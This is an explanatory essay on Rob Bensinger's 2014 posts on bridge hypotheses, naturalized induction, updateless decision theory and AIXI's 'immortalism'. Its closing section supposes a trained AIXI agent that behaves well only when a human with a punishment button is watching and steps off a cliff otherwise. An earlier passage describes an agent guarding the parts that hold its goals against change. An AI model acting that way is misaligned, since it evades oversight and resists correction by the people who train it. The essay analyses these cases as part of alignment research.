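# Bensinger's "Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?" and naturalized induction

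## What a bridge hypothesis is and why a learner needs one

A bridge hypothesis is a belief about how a reasoner's sense data or other inner states correspond to the physical world it believes it lives in. An example is "When I register green, light of about this wavelength is reaching my camera." In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, posted on the community blog LessWrong on 25 January 2014, Rob Bensinger asked whether a reasoner that is itself part of the physical world could drop such beliefs and rely on physics alone. He concluded that it probably could not, except possibly under updateless decision theory, in which an agent never revises its beliefs.

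Bensinger wrote five posts on the wider problem, called naturalized induction. This one came second, though it appears third in the collected edition, *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020). The series began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to build AI that would reliably act in people's interest. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a single paper on another open problem had taken about two months of researcher time, and the institute wanted a less time-consuming way to describe the rest. So Eliezer Yudkowsky, its one full-time researcher, wrote his thoughts on the problem in a Facebook group, and Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into readable posts. Yudkowsky had suggested using Facebook for first drafts in an October 2013 meeting, which is transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).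 Louie Helm, the deputy director, coordinated the project. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, had a smaller documented role, announcing the last three posts in a newsletter of 18 March (Muehlhauser, 2014).

The opening post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, came out in December 2013 and laid the groundwork that the January post takes for granted.

### Why physics alone predicts no sense data

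The learner in question holds a stock of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and shifts those probabilities as data come in. Bayes' rule fixes the size of the shift:

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

Here H is a hypothesis and O an observation. P(H), the prior, is the probability of H before the observation, and P(H | O) is its probability afterwards. P(O | H), the likelihood, measures how strongly the learner would expect O if H were true. When the learner observes O, probability shifts towards hypotheses that made O likely and away from those that made it unlikely.

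Let H be a purely physical hypothesis that lists where every particle is and the laws by which they move, and let O be "blue, upper left of my visual field". P(O | H) has no value, because H gives the particles' positions and momenta but contains neither "blue" nor "my". Even if H were completely correct, a learner couldn't tell whether to expect blue until it added a rule that particles in a certain arrangement and location amount to its seeing blue.

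Any rule of that sort is a bridge rule. If W is the physical hypothesis and b is the bridge rule, P(O | W, b) is defined even though P(O | W) is not, and the learner updates the probability of the pair (W, b) as data arrive. We call b a bridge hypothesis if the learner is uncertain about it and can revise it in response to evidence, and a bridge axiom if the designers build it in as certain, so that no evidence can change it.

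Bayes' rule also needs a prior, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite record perfectly and so have the same likelihood. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend the prior used in Solomonoff induction, which is named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff induction combines Bayes' rule with algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be and still produce a given output. Its hypotheses are computer programs that generate data, and a program L bits long gets a prior weight of about 2^(−L). That is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, which covers all programs, so the scheme serves as an ideal. This section uses only its simplicity prior, which gives shorter descriptions more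 weight.

### Cai and the colored tiles

Bensinger's worked example is an imaginary agent called Cai. All it has experienced so far is sixteen colors in four groups, where C is cyan, Y yellow and M magenta:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Its task is to predict the next group. Cai starts from some assumptions, as any learner must. Its world is a cellular automaton, here a closed three-by-three grid of white, gray and black tiles, in which each tile's next shade depends only on the tiles around it and diagonal neighbors have no influence. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, describes Cai's picture of itself as a black tile at the center of the grid. Cai therefore touches four tiles. Its visual field also has four quadrants, so it conjectures that each quadrant shows one neighbor, in the order south, west, north, east. (Words like "conjectures" are shorthand here. Cai is a program that weighs predictions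 as though it held these beliefs.)

Hypothesis A pairs black with cyan, white with yellow and gray with magenta, in every direction. The physical laws needed to fit the record are then fairly complicated. Adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white tile and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black.

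Hypothesis B has only the first of these laws: adjacent gray and white tiles exchange shades, and nothing else ever changes. Because its laws are simpler, its bridge has to be more complex. It uses the same color pairs as A's bridge, plus a rule that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would.

The rules are simple enough to run by hand. On both hypotheses the center and the bottom row stay black, so only the five tiles from west over the top to east need tracking. In the table, "exchange" means that a gray tile trades with all its white neighbors at once. With this reading, both hypotheses reproduce all sixteen colors.

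| Step | Colors | A: west, northwest, north, northeast, east | B: the same five tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white, white, gray | white, white, white, white, gray |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white, white, gray, white | white, white, white, gray, white |
| 3 | CYCM | white, white, black, white, gray | white, white, gray, white, gray |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white, white, gray, white | white, gray, white, gray, white |
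| 5 | still to come | white, white, black, white, gray (CYCM) | gray, white, gray, white, gray (CMCM) |

The two histories diverge at step 3, when Cai sees cyan in the north. Under A the tile there is black, and under B it is gray but looks black. The gray tile causes different changes, which reach the west by step 5, where A predicts yellow and B predicts magenta. The bridges of A and B agree completely about the west, so the predictions differ because A and B now imply different physical tiles there, even though they initially differed only over how one tile in the north looks.

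At step 4, though, both hypotheses have a likelihood of exactly 1, so only the prior can separate them. A has a simpler bridge than B but more complex physics. As an invented example, suppose A takes 60 bits of physics and 10 of bridge, while B takes 40 bits of physics and 35 of bridge. A totals 70 bits and B 75, so the simplicity prior favors A by 2^5, or 32 to 1. If the designers decide that bridges matter less and give their bits half weight, A totals 65 and B 57.5, and the prior favors B by 2^7.5, or about 181 to 1. The two hypotheses tie when each bridge bit has a weight of 0.8. Cai's best guess about the laws of nature therefore depends on a choice of weight that no observation has informed so far.

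In this small case, the next four colors will distinguish the rival hypotheses. Real rivals can agree on the data for much longer, which is one reason Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". A designer who sorts hypotheses into physical and bridging ones may penalize complexity too much or too little in one group relative to the other.

A learner that penalizes complicated bridges far too little or far too much will reach absurd conclusions. If the penalty is too small, the learner can explain its whole life by a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some elaborate experience. The physics is tiny, and all the complexity is in the bridge. If the penalty is too large, the learner will prefer the simplest bridge available, which is that whatever it experiences exists just as experienced. It then concludes that the world is a series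 of objects shaped like its own mental states, which moves all the complexity into the physics.

Penalizing every bit of complexity equally, whether it is in the physical hypothesis or the bridge hypothesis, seems like the natural policy. It discourages oversimplifying either half, since complexity removed from one is counted in the other. It is less clear what determines the lengths being compared. A bridge hypothesis connects an agent's private format to physics, and its length in bits depends on the language used to write it. Bensinger's toy example shows that the trade-off between the two halves exists and has consequences, but leaves open how to weigh complexity in one against complexity in the other.

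### The type error

Cai thinks of tiles as black, white and gray, but its experience comes in cyan, yellow and magenta. Bensinger considers having Cai use the color words for both and finds that it would still need a bridge hypothesis. A cyan tile that Cai supposes to exist is different from a cyan patch in its visual field, and a shared name only makes them easier to confuse.

The mismatch is called a type error, after the programming fault in which code tries to compare or combine values of different kinds, such as a number and a word. An agent's model of the universe describes atoms or quantum fields, but its sense data arrive in whatever format its mind uses, with nothing to identify the underlying physics. Even if the data happened to have exactly the same form as the basic ingredients of nature, the agent could never be certain that nothing more basic lay beneath them. So it needs a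 translation between its sense data and its model, and that translation may be wrong.

An agent faces the same gap when it examines its own hardware. An AI might decode its visual field into ones and zeros, then look at itself under a microscope and find transistors at positive and negative voltage. Even with about as close a view of its own physics as a mind could hope to get, it would still have to work out whether positive voltage corresponds to an introspected 1 or an introspected 0. Either answer is a bridge hypothesis, though a very simple one. Humans had to discover much more to connect their thoughts to their brains. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people identified it as the organ that does their thinking only after they had opened heads and looked through microscopes, relying throughout on the eyes and visual cortex they were trying to understand.

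Cai's picture of itself is also wrong, because a single black tile is far too simple to run Cai's computations. Either those computations happen outside the grid, or the grid has much finer structure than Cai supposes. To predict its own behavior, Cai will need bridges to whatever it really runs on. In a later version of the example, Bensinger gives Cai a body of several tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. One bridge links Cai's perceptions to the sensor, and another links its decisions to the motor. Even without a complete map of itself, Cai can work out from these bridges that a broken sensor would leave its actions badly matched to the world, so it should protect the sensor.

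Bridge hypotheses cover more than mappings from colors to tiles. Data here are any internal facts that a learner uses to update its beliefs. A sense of how much memory is in use would count, because it is evidence that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. A bridge hypothesis can also link a decision to its effects, or assert that a sensation is identical to a certain physical state. In a reply beneath the January post, Bensinger extends the idea to other agents' experiences and to beliefs that people hold without being aware of them. He suggests the name "computational" or "functional" bridge hypothesis for the latter, since no experience is being linked to the physical world.

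### Why not fix the bridge in advance?

Designers could spare an agent all of this by installing one bridge rule as an axiom, but Bensinger objects that they do not know enough to do so. Nobody is completely certain how a given machine's perceptual states arise from physics, or even that present physics is final, and programming a machine never to doubt its rule does not give it the knowledge that would justify such certainty. An accurate rule can also become false after a hardware upgrade, and an agent that may modify itself has to expect many upgrades.

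Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero, because the rule only multiplies. Suppose Cai's designers install the plain color rule of Hypothesis A as an axiom, but B is true. At step 5 Cai sees CMCM, and A's laws fail. Cai can never arrive at the correct explanation, that gray tiles to the north look black. It has to add a law to its physics to account for the magenta in the west, and it may need to add more as it misreads more tiles to the north. It might still predict colors fairly well for a long time while its beliefs about the tiles become less accurate. That might be good enough for an agent that only wants to forecast its own sensations, but not for one whose job is to turn tiles gray, because it would be wrong about which tiles are already gray.

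Designers who replace the axiom with hypotheses must still decide some things in advance, since every learner begins with a built-in prior, but evidence can now correct a mistake in that prior. For this to work, Bensinger requires bridge hypotheses diverse enough to express the many ways an agent's experiences can depend on the physical world, along with a sensible prior over them. His main example of an agent without bridge hypotheses is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent based on Solomonoff's scheme.

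Bensinger defines naturalized induction as the task of building an algorithm that generalizes and predicts accurately from data while treating itself, its input data and its output hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. The opposite is Cartesian induction, named after René Descartes, in which the reasoner assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. Bridge hypotheses are meant to reconcile the claim that sense data are physical with the type error, which sets sense data apart from physics. The data are physical events, but the agent handles them in a format that does not reveal this. A bridge hypothesis is the agent's fallible guess about which physical events they are.

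MIRI credited two papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, from 2011 and 2012, as earlier work on the problem, but judged that earlier work of this kind had not produced good solutions. A wiki entry with the same title as Bensinger's collected series, *Naturalized Induction*, divides the problem into parts, including choosing a formalism for hypotheses, deciding how exotic a physics the agent must be able to consider, and reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. The part about bridges, labeled "first-person reductionism", is to find a formal account of bridge hypotheses with reasonable priors over them, which the apricot universe shows to be missing. As of *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger considered it an open problem even to state how bridge hypotheses should work in principle.

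## Whether an agent could drop its bridge hypotheses

Bensinger opened the January 2014 post with reasons to want to do without bridge hypotheses. A designer who sorts beliefs into "physical" and "bridge" imposes an artificial distinction that may be hard to change later. The complexity penalties can be wrong for either category, as Cai's two hypotheses showed. If an agent also extends its visual cortex, or its machine equivalent, onto new circuits and begins to have new kinds of experience, a scheme for writing bridge hypotheses that suited its old brain may fail to predict those experiences at all.

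Bensinger admits that the approach also depends on the hope that a bridge can meaningfully be called "correct", even though a statement about which physical settings an agent calls "green" is quite unlike an ordinary description of the world. It also depends on the hope that a self-modifying agent will be robust enough to recover quickly from a mistaken bridge.

### The case for elimination

A physicalist has a more principled objection. If the world is purely physical, so are the agent and its sensations. An agent that completely understood itself and its surroundings would find that its account of its visual field described the same thing as its account of the circuits that produce the field. Fully accurate beliefs should resemble the world, and the world isn't divided into sensation and matter. On this view, an agent needs bridge hypotheses only while its understanding is incomplete, and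 wanting to keep them forever sounds like dualism.

Bensinger answers "yes and no". He accepts that no deep metaphysical divide separates mind from matter. Early thinkers could not see how to reduce mind to matter, and a number of philosophers concluded that there was such a divide. The sciences of mind gradually undermined that conclusion, but people still have separate words, concepts and intuitions for thoughts and for brains. They may always find it useful to explain some things by beliefs and goals, even when they have a full physical account. Two descriptions can refer to one thing and both remain useful, as "temperature" and "average energy of molecular motion" do for a gas.

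The elimination argument confuses what beliefs are about with how an agent should build them. Bensinger points out that having one universe is no reason to view it with one eye, just as having one Earth is no reason to walk on one leg. He thinks the mistake is easier to see with the leg because nobody confuses legs with the ground, whereas people often confuse maps with territories. Reductionism limits what a reasoner can sensibly believe about the world, but "it doesn't restrict the idiom of our maps".

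This answers the charge of dualism, but it shows only that an agent can keep two kinds of description without error. Bensinger needs a further argument to show that an agent must keep both.

### Taking the learner apart

Learning from experience requires a process that causes updates, a process that gets updated, and a link between them. Bensinger removes these from Cai one at a time. Without the process that gets updated, Cai has no memory or expectations, so it sees an endless stream of colors that suggest nothing to it about the world. Without the process that causes updates, Cai is a set of fixed world-models with no sensory input. With both processes but no link between them, Cai collects visual data, discards all of it, and never revises its beliefs. In terms of Bayes' rule, the first version of Cai has no hypotheses (H), the second has no observations (O), and the third has both but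 no value for P(O | H).

Bensinger allows that a single process might handle both perception and expectation, leaving nothing to link, but he cannot picture it. He compares merging perceptions and hypotheses to getting an agent to smell colors. The two differ in kind because they do different jobs, and an agent that reasons about its own thinking has to represent them as different or it will make systematic mistakes.

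A footnote extends the comparison to beliefs that can bridge two senses, with no hypothesized physical state at either end. An example is "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate" (a compound that tastes of bananas). So a reasoner may need a translation wherever two of its internal formats meet, not just between mind and matter. This helps Bensinger answer the charge of dualism, but it also makes bridges look rather ordinary. Someone who learns that a banana taste goes with yellow has learned a correlation, and it isn't obvious why such a belief should belong to a special category with its own complexity penalty.

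### Does the link have to be a hypothesis?

The removals make a good case that data must affect the model somehow. A bridge hypothesis is more specific. It is a link that the agent represents explicitly, keeps separate from its physics and treats as uncertain. A thermostat has a link between its sensor and its switch but no belief about that link. If the sensor drifts, the thermostat heats the room to the wrong temperature and can't detect the drift. This suggests that an agent needs an explicit, uncertain link when the link might be wrong and the agent has to notice. Readers raised several relevant objections in 2014.

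One commenter on the opening post agreed that people think in terms of an outside world plus rules for how it looks, but considered this just a convenient way for the brain to use its dedicated hardware for modeling objects. Infinitely many other models fit the same experiences, and some need no bridging rules. This seems right for an agent that only has to predict its experiences, since Cai could look for patterns in the colors themselves and never mention tiles. But an agent that is supposed to turn tiles gray needs beliefs about tiles, which a pattern in colors doesn't contain, so it still needs bridge hypotheses.

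In a comment on the January post, a commenter called Manfred described an agent at the opposite extreme, which "knows" only about the world and represents every perception as a change in its world-model. If Cai worked this way, its program would still need a rule for which change to make when cyan appears in the north. If the program writes "black tile to the north", it contains Hypothesis A's color rule as a bridge axiom, which Cai can no longer doubt.

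A more careful version of the same agent would put its own sensor into the model. Cyan would then cause it to write "my northern sensor is in state 7", and it would use ordinary physical reasoning to work back from the sensor to the tile. All the uncertainty about how gray tiles affect sensors would become uncertainty about physics. This would move most of the bridge's content to where the agent already has methods for weighing evidence. The agent would still need to assume that this object in the model is the one delivering the data, and that state 7 is the state it registers as cyan. Bensinger's AI with the microscope is in the same position when it decides whether positive voltage is an introspected 1 or 0, so the remaining bridge can be as small as one bit.

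Vanessa Kosoy, posting as Squark, reported a formalism with no explicit division between "universe" and "bridge". The agent starts with an "innate model" of reality that already contains bridging rules, and Kosoy described every hypothesis as mapped onto that model in some sense. This counts against the claim that the two kinds of belief must be separate, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can do without uncertainty about how the physical world connects to its perceptions. If a new physical theory has to connect to the innate model before it predicts anything, there may be several ways to connect it, and choosing between them looks a lot like choosing between bridges. Another commenter, Luke_A_Somers, saw no reason to try to eliminate bridges, because a physical layer is a powerful idea and anyone who uses one has to get from it to perceptions.

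Alex Flint worried that believing in a bridge hypothesis requires drawing "a bright red line" between the agent's internal information processing and the rest of the world. Flint asked readers to imagine a running AI made of gears and pulleys. Someone who looks inside finds more gears and pulleys, and nothing in the machinery marks where "internal" processing begins. An observer may find it convenient to treat some of the gears as an optimizer, but that boundary is part of the observer's model of the machine. Flint offered no replacement and said only that the line should give people pause.

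In a footnote, Bensinger calls this close to the post's question, but he shifts the emphasis. An outside observer can decline to divide the machine up, but the machine can't so easily decline to reduce its own mental types to physics, because its data reach it in those types either way. This is a fair reply on whether some distinction exists in the agent's map, but Flint had already allowed that. It doesn't settle which gears the designer should count as the source of data, and the same difficulty came up again when Yudkowsky and Wei Dai argued about new sensors.

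An agent can't rely on evidence to correct one part of its bridge hypothesis, as it usually can with uncertain beliefs. A commenter asked what happens to a correct bridge when part of the agent is destroyed. Bensinger replied that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should cover the physical conditions under which the agent has no data at all. The agent can revise this belief if it learns something new about death, but it can't update after dying, so the belief has to be right in advance. He left open whether the agent's location in the world is part of the bridge or given beforehand.

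### How updateless decision theory avoids an explicit bridge

Bensinger knew of only one candidate for escaping the argument, updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai, who had proposed it, brought it up in discussions of the problem, as did Vladimir Slepnev and Jim Babcock. UDT removes bridge hypotheses in what Bensinger calls "a particularly bold way", by removing updatable hypotheses altogether. He said he did not understand UDT well enough to say how it bore on naturalized induction.

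Slepnev explained the mechanism in a comment that Dai endorsed. The agent has a prior over world-programs, each of which is a complete computation that needs no input from outside. One of them might be a cellular automaton that contains a computer, which runs an operating system, which runs the agent. No label in the code marks the agent's part, and the agent does not know in advance what a transistor is. It does know its own source code, thanks to quining, a programming trick that lets a program contain a full description of itself. It then searches for theorems of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs thus, this world-program returns that value", where the value measures how good the outcome is. In symbols, it chooses

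f* = the map f that maximizes Σ P(w) × U(w, f)

Here w is a world-program, P(w) is its prior weight, and U(w, f) is the value that w returns if the agent's program implements the map f. The sum runs over all world-programs. The agent then finds its actual input in f* and takes the action listed there.

To prove such a theorem, the agent has to notice that some events in the world-program behave as inputs and others as outputs, and that they depend on each other as its own program specifies. In effect, the agent finds its transistors during the proof, so it doesn't need a separate belief that those transistors are its own.

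An invented example shows where the bridge hypothesis ends up. A robot must touch a tile that is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and its camera sends it one bit. Worlds with standard wiring, where 0 means left and 1 means right, have three quarters of the prior weight. The wiring is reversed in the rest. Touching the tile is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

| Map from input to action | Average value, standard wiring | Average value, reversed wiring | Weighted total |
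|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left on 0, right on 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right on 0, left on 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The robot picks the third map without ever holding the belief "0 means left". Each world-program includes the wiring as a fact, and the prior weights of three quarters and one quarter now represent the robot's remaining uncertainty about it.

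Now suppose the world always begins with a practice tile on the left, so that the robot receives two bits. The map "go left if the second bit matches the first, otherwise go right" scores 1 under both wirings, so the robot will choose it. The robot then appears to use the practice tile to learn how its camera works, but its weights have not changed. It is carrying out a plan that already covered every sequence of bits. So UDT can do without bridge hypotheses, in the strict sense of beliefs that evidence changes, and still achieve their purpose, but only if the prior includes the right wirings. Bensinger's demand for a diverse stock of bridge hypotheses therefore still applies, but to the prior over worlds.

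### Is that a solution?

Yudkowsky and the supporters of UDT had already disagreed about whether the theory was naturalistic. He said it put the algorithm in "a Cartesian bubble" apart from its environment, and he had in mind a version in which the universe is a function that takes the agent as an argument. Slepnev and Dai answered that theirs had never worked that way. In their version, the agent is somewhere inside the universe's code, possibly mixed up with everything else, and has to infer its effects by logic. They seem to have been right on that point, since their universe doesn't take the agent as an argument and so isn't separated from it at the outset.

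The main exchange took place in March 2014, in the comments on Bensinger's later post about AIXI. Dai asked whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time writing up a problem that had already been solved. Dai's argument used Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anyone who knows the theorem can predict that no physical computer searching for a solution will find one. Logical facts therefore have physical consequences, and an agent's decision is also a logical fact, about what a certain algorithm outputs. An agent may be unsure whether a machine is really searching for counterexamples, or whether a physical system really implements the agent's own algorithm. Dai regarded these as two instances of one problem, which any generally intelligent system must solve to apply mathematics to the world. If so, there is no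 need for bridge hypotheses specific to agents and their experiences.

Yudkowsky granted that UDT might well answer part of the question of how to write bridging laws, which he found exciting, but he didn't consider it a full solution. The equation he used for UDT maximizes over maps from sensory sequences to actions, so it takes the sensory sequences as given. If the same agent received its data in a different encoding, say with every bit flipped, the right map for the new format should follow logically from the right map for the old one. That would remove some of the freedom in choosing a bridge. Yudkowsky agreed with this in principle, but the argument relied on a "math intuition module", a component for judging mathematical claims the agent hasn't proved, and nobody had one.

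He also listed questions that UDT leaves open: what prior to use over universes, exactly how to identify the processes in a universe that are computationally equivalent to the agent, how to reason about objects without simulating their atoms, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself. Dai agreed that the prior was unsolved. Another reader had asked what a UDT agent would do if its world-models were made of quarks and quarks turned out to have parts. The reply was that Dai had suggested counting every mathematical structure as a possible world, which allows for that discovery but makes it hard to specify what the agent should value.

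Dai thought that answers about how to reason at several levels and about oneself might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the agent has not worked out. Yudkowsky was skeptical, and compared this to expecting the one true prior to follow from the development of probability theory.

Their sharpest disagreement was over sensors. Dai saw no difficulty, since a preprocessor can turn whatever the sensors deliver into a digital format, and UDT can compute the best map from that format to actions. He asked why anyone would need to handle a case with no fixed boundary around the senses. Yudkowsky asked what happens when the agent adds a new sensor, because the old map has no entries for the new data. The old agent could treat the upgraded machine as a successor that it builds, but it would then have to trust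 its successor's reasoning, and Löb's theorem makes such trust hard to justify by proof. Yudkowsky found it more natural to give the AI a bridge hypothesis and let it treat arbitrary events in its memory as observations.

This objection is better than the general charge of Cartesianism because it identifies something a real machine would do and requires a procedure for it. It isn't conclusive, since a map that covers long enough sequences of inputs could include instructions for building and using new sensors, though Yudkowsky's worry about trust would then apply to the resulting machine. Kosoy replied that input channels and arbitrary memory events had similar status in a newer formalism, the updateless intelligence metric. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy's later work with Alexander Appel, an agent locates itself by determining which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code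 on.

Dai's remaining defense was that reducing one problem to another counts as solving it if the other has to be solved anyway. Bensinger disagreed, writing that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches something important about the original. One could fold every problem in AI safety into the choice of a utility function without getting any closer to an answer. UDT meets the second condition fairly well, since it shows how an agent could find itself in a world-program without a special rule for doing so. It is less clear that UDT makes the problem easier, because its theorem search relies on proofs that a limited agent mostly can't find.

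Dai also thought AIXI's defects were too obvious to need a long series of posts. Bensinger wanted them spelled out, with concrete cases in which a UDT agent does better. He argued that if AIXI ran into a problem that another theory could formally solve, even people who doubted UDT would have reason to be excited.

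## What goes wrong when the bridge is fixed: the case against AIXI

Bensinger used AIXI to show what happens when designers install one bridge rule and never let evidence change it. He chose AIXI because it is otherwise such a strong learner. It predicts by a version of Solomonoff induction, which never does worse than any computable predictor by more than a fixed amount. If the best rule for the data is 1,000 bits long, 1,000 bits of evidence are enough for that rule to rank first. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but this also means that its mistakes can't come from a lack of computing power.

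### Two machines that trade bits

Bensinger explains the framework behind AIXI with two Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Alice is the agent and Everett is its environment. Each has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for calculations. They take turns, and whatever bit one prints appears on the other's input tape.

In a small version, Alice considers four hypotheses about Everett, each with 25% probability: Everett always prints 0, always prints 1, copies Alice's last bit, or reverses it. Alice prints 1, and Everett answers with 1. This eliminates "always 0" and "reverse", so the other two hypotheses rise to 50% each. If Alice's goal is to receive 1s, it will now print 1 forever, because both remaining hypotheses predict a 1 in reply. With more hypotheses, Alice can handle more kinds of Everett, and researchers in Solomonoff's tradition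 aim to include every computable hypothesis.

All these hypotheses share the same bridge axiom, that what Everett prints is what Alice perceives. Alice can't consider that Everett might erase Alice's work tape or rewrite Alice's program, because in this framework Everett can only print bits. A real environment can do much more, such as melt a robot in a volcano, and the bits that reach the robot's camera have little to do with its destruction.

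Richer physics would not solve this. Cai's grid of tiles could serve as Everett's work tape, with each color coded as two bits. Cai would then be a Cartesian agent, and it might expect to keep seeing colors after its own tiles were destroyed. A naturalized Cai would protect its sensor, and the same reasoning would lead it to protect the parts that hold its goals. If it wants more gray tiles and learns which part of its body makes it pursue them, it will avoid changes to that part without needing a programmer to list them as dangerous, as a Cartesian Cai would.

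### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a rule that amounts to this, if rewards count equally up to a final cycle m:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

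ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), over all programs p that print e₁…eₘ when fed a₁…aₘ

Here argmax(aₜ) picks the action that makes the rest of the line largest, Σ(eₜ) sums over every possible percept, and L(p) is the length of program p in bits. AIXI discards every program that contradicts its percepts so far. The remaining programs predict the results of each course of action, and shorter programs get more weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action in every later cycle.

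Two features of the formula make AIXI a Cartesian agent. First, percepts appear only as the output of a program, which is Alice's bridge axiom again. Second, actions appear as free choices that no program predicts, and the later maximizations assume that AIXI will still exist, with its memory intact, to perform them.

AIXI also can't be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable programs and AIXI isn't computable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and gives each a time limit t. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, which is more than 10^300 for programs of 1,000 bits, and it is still too long to be one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter describe the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. Since Hutter invented AIXI, the dispute is more about how much harm its dualism does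 than about whether it is dualist.

### The anvil

Suppose AIXI runs on some impossibly powerful computer inside a robot. It has done well at science, so its owners let it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. All its hypotheses predict further percepts, so it compared the sights and rewards that might follow the impact but didn't consider that there might be none. Bensinger calls this flaw "immortalism".

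Bensinger argues that the obvious repair, allowing programs that halt, would still not make AIXI expect to die. A HALT instruction takes extra bits, and AIXI has never observed a halt. For any program that fits the record and then halts, a shorter one fits the record equally well and continues. If the clause "halt when the anvil fills the view" adds 20 bits, the halting program starts with about a millionth of the shorter program's prior weight, and nothing AIXI observes while it survives can narrow that gap.

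Bensinger develops the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests adding a third symbol, DEATH, to the programs' 0s and 1s, and deleting every program that prints any other symbol after it. Bensinger gives the same answer as for HALT. Xia points out that a Solomonoff predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well expect 2 and then 0 forever, so an ending can be the simplest continuation. Bensinger replies that a robot's experiences on the way to a cliff look nothing like a countdown. Its past runs of 0s have always been followed by a 1, and its past punishments have always stopped.

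One commenter disputed the claim about program length, arguing that after enough experience, the shortest programs that fit the data should be those that model how the world works, including the robot's camera and wiring. Such a program needs no special clause for the anvil, because the camera breaks under the same laws as everything else, while a program that keeps predicting pictures after the camera is flattened does need one. Another reader objected that every program AIXI gives significant weight must already treat the robot as special, since it has to output exactly the data the robot receives. But a program that reads the signal from one wire will read a dead signal once the wire is dead, so the first commenter seems to be right about this case.

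AIXI would then have to treat a dead signal as something to avoid. An anonymous AIXI specialist, replying to Bensinger's posts, saw no real difference between having no more percepts and receiving a constant percept of "nothing" with a fixed reward, possibly the lowest possible. AIXI's hypotheses already include this constant percept. Bensinger had argued that a program ending in endless blanks is always more complex than one ending in garbage. This is hard to accept, because endless blanks are among the simplest things a program can print. The extra complexity comes from specifying when the blanks start, and a program that models the camera gets that from its physics.

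Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found a place for death in AIXI's existing mathematics, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another, so the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Bensinger had mentioned this shortfall in a footnote as a technical complication. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret it as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

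P(death next) = 1 − Σ P(next percept | history, action)

Since no rewards follow death, it has a value of 0, and whether AIXI avoids it depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.4 in each of its ten remaining cycles. Staying alive is worth 4, so it avoids the anvil. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −6, so it prefers the anvil. The same subtraction would not change the choices of an agent that could not die. Martin, Everitt and Hutter also proved that the agent becomes more confident of its survival over time, because each cycle it survives is evidence against the programs that might have stopped. So AIXI can represent death, but it grows more confident of surviving, much as Bensinger feared.

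A commenter called V_V attributed AIXI's risk of destroying itself to trial-and-error learning rather than dualism. V_V argued that any agent that learns this way may destroy itself in a world where some actions can't be undone, whether or not it has a model of itself. According to V_V, the early AIXI papers avoided this difficulty by assuming ergodicity, which roughly means that an agent can always recover from its mistakes. V_V's proposed remedy was built-in knowledge or supervision. Bensinger replied that people avoid dangers that evolution never prepared them for because they see others die and regard themselves as the same kind of thing. He argued that AIXI can't do this because it can't regard itself as one of the agents it observes. V_V answered that people can do it only because they have an innate concept of being dead and assume that it brings low reward.

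AIXI might learn about the danger without comparing itself with anyone else. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* imagined a single AIXI agent running on machines in several cities that share their data. Whenever it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn this pattern and infer that losing the last machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. Another commenter, who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, reported Hutter's view that it will not matter in practice, because an agent can model its hardware by watching itself act through its own camera. Both replies support V_V's diagnosis, since they suggest that AIXI could learn about the anvil if it survived long enough to collect the data.

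Xia suggests supplying that data through training. A human with a button could lower AIXI's reward whenever it lifts the anvil or walks towards a volcano, and a Solomonoff predictor that has been trained on eight such dangers should be good at recognizing a ninth. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers think is deadly, and they may overlook some dangers. It might also notice that it is punished only when a hand is near the button, and then step off a cliff when nobody is watching. If it suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom, small punishments won't stop it. To stop it, the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still receive.

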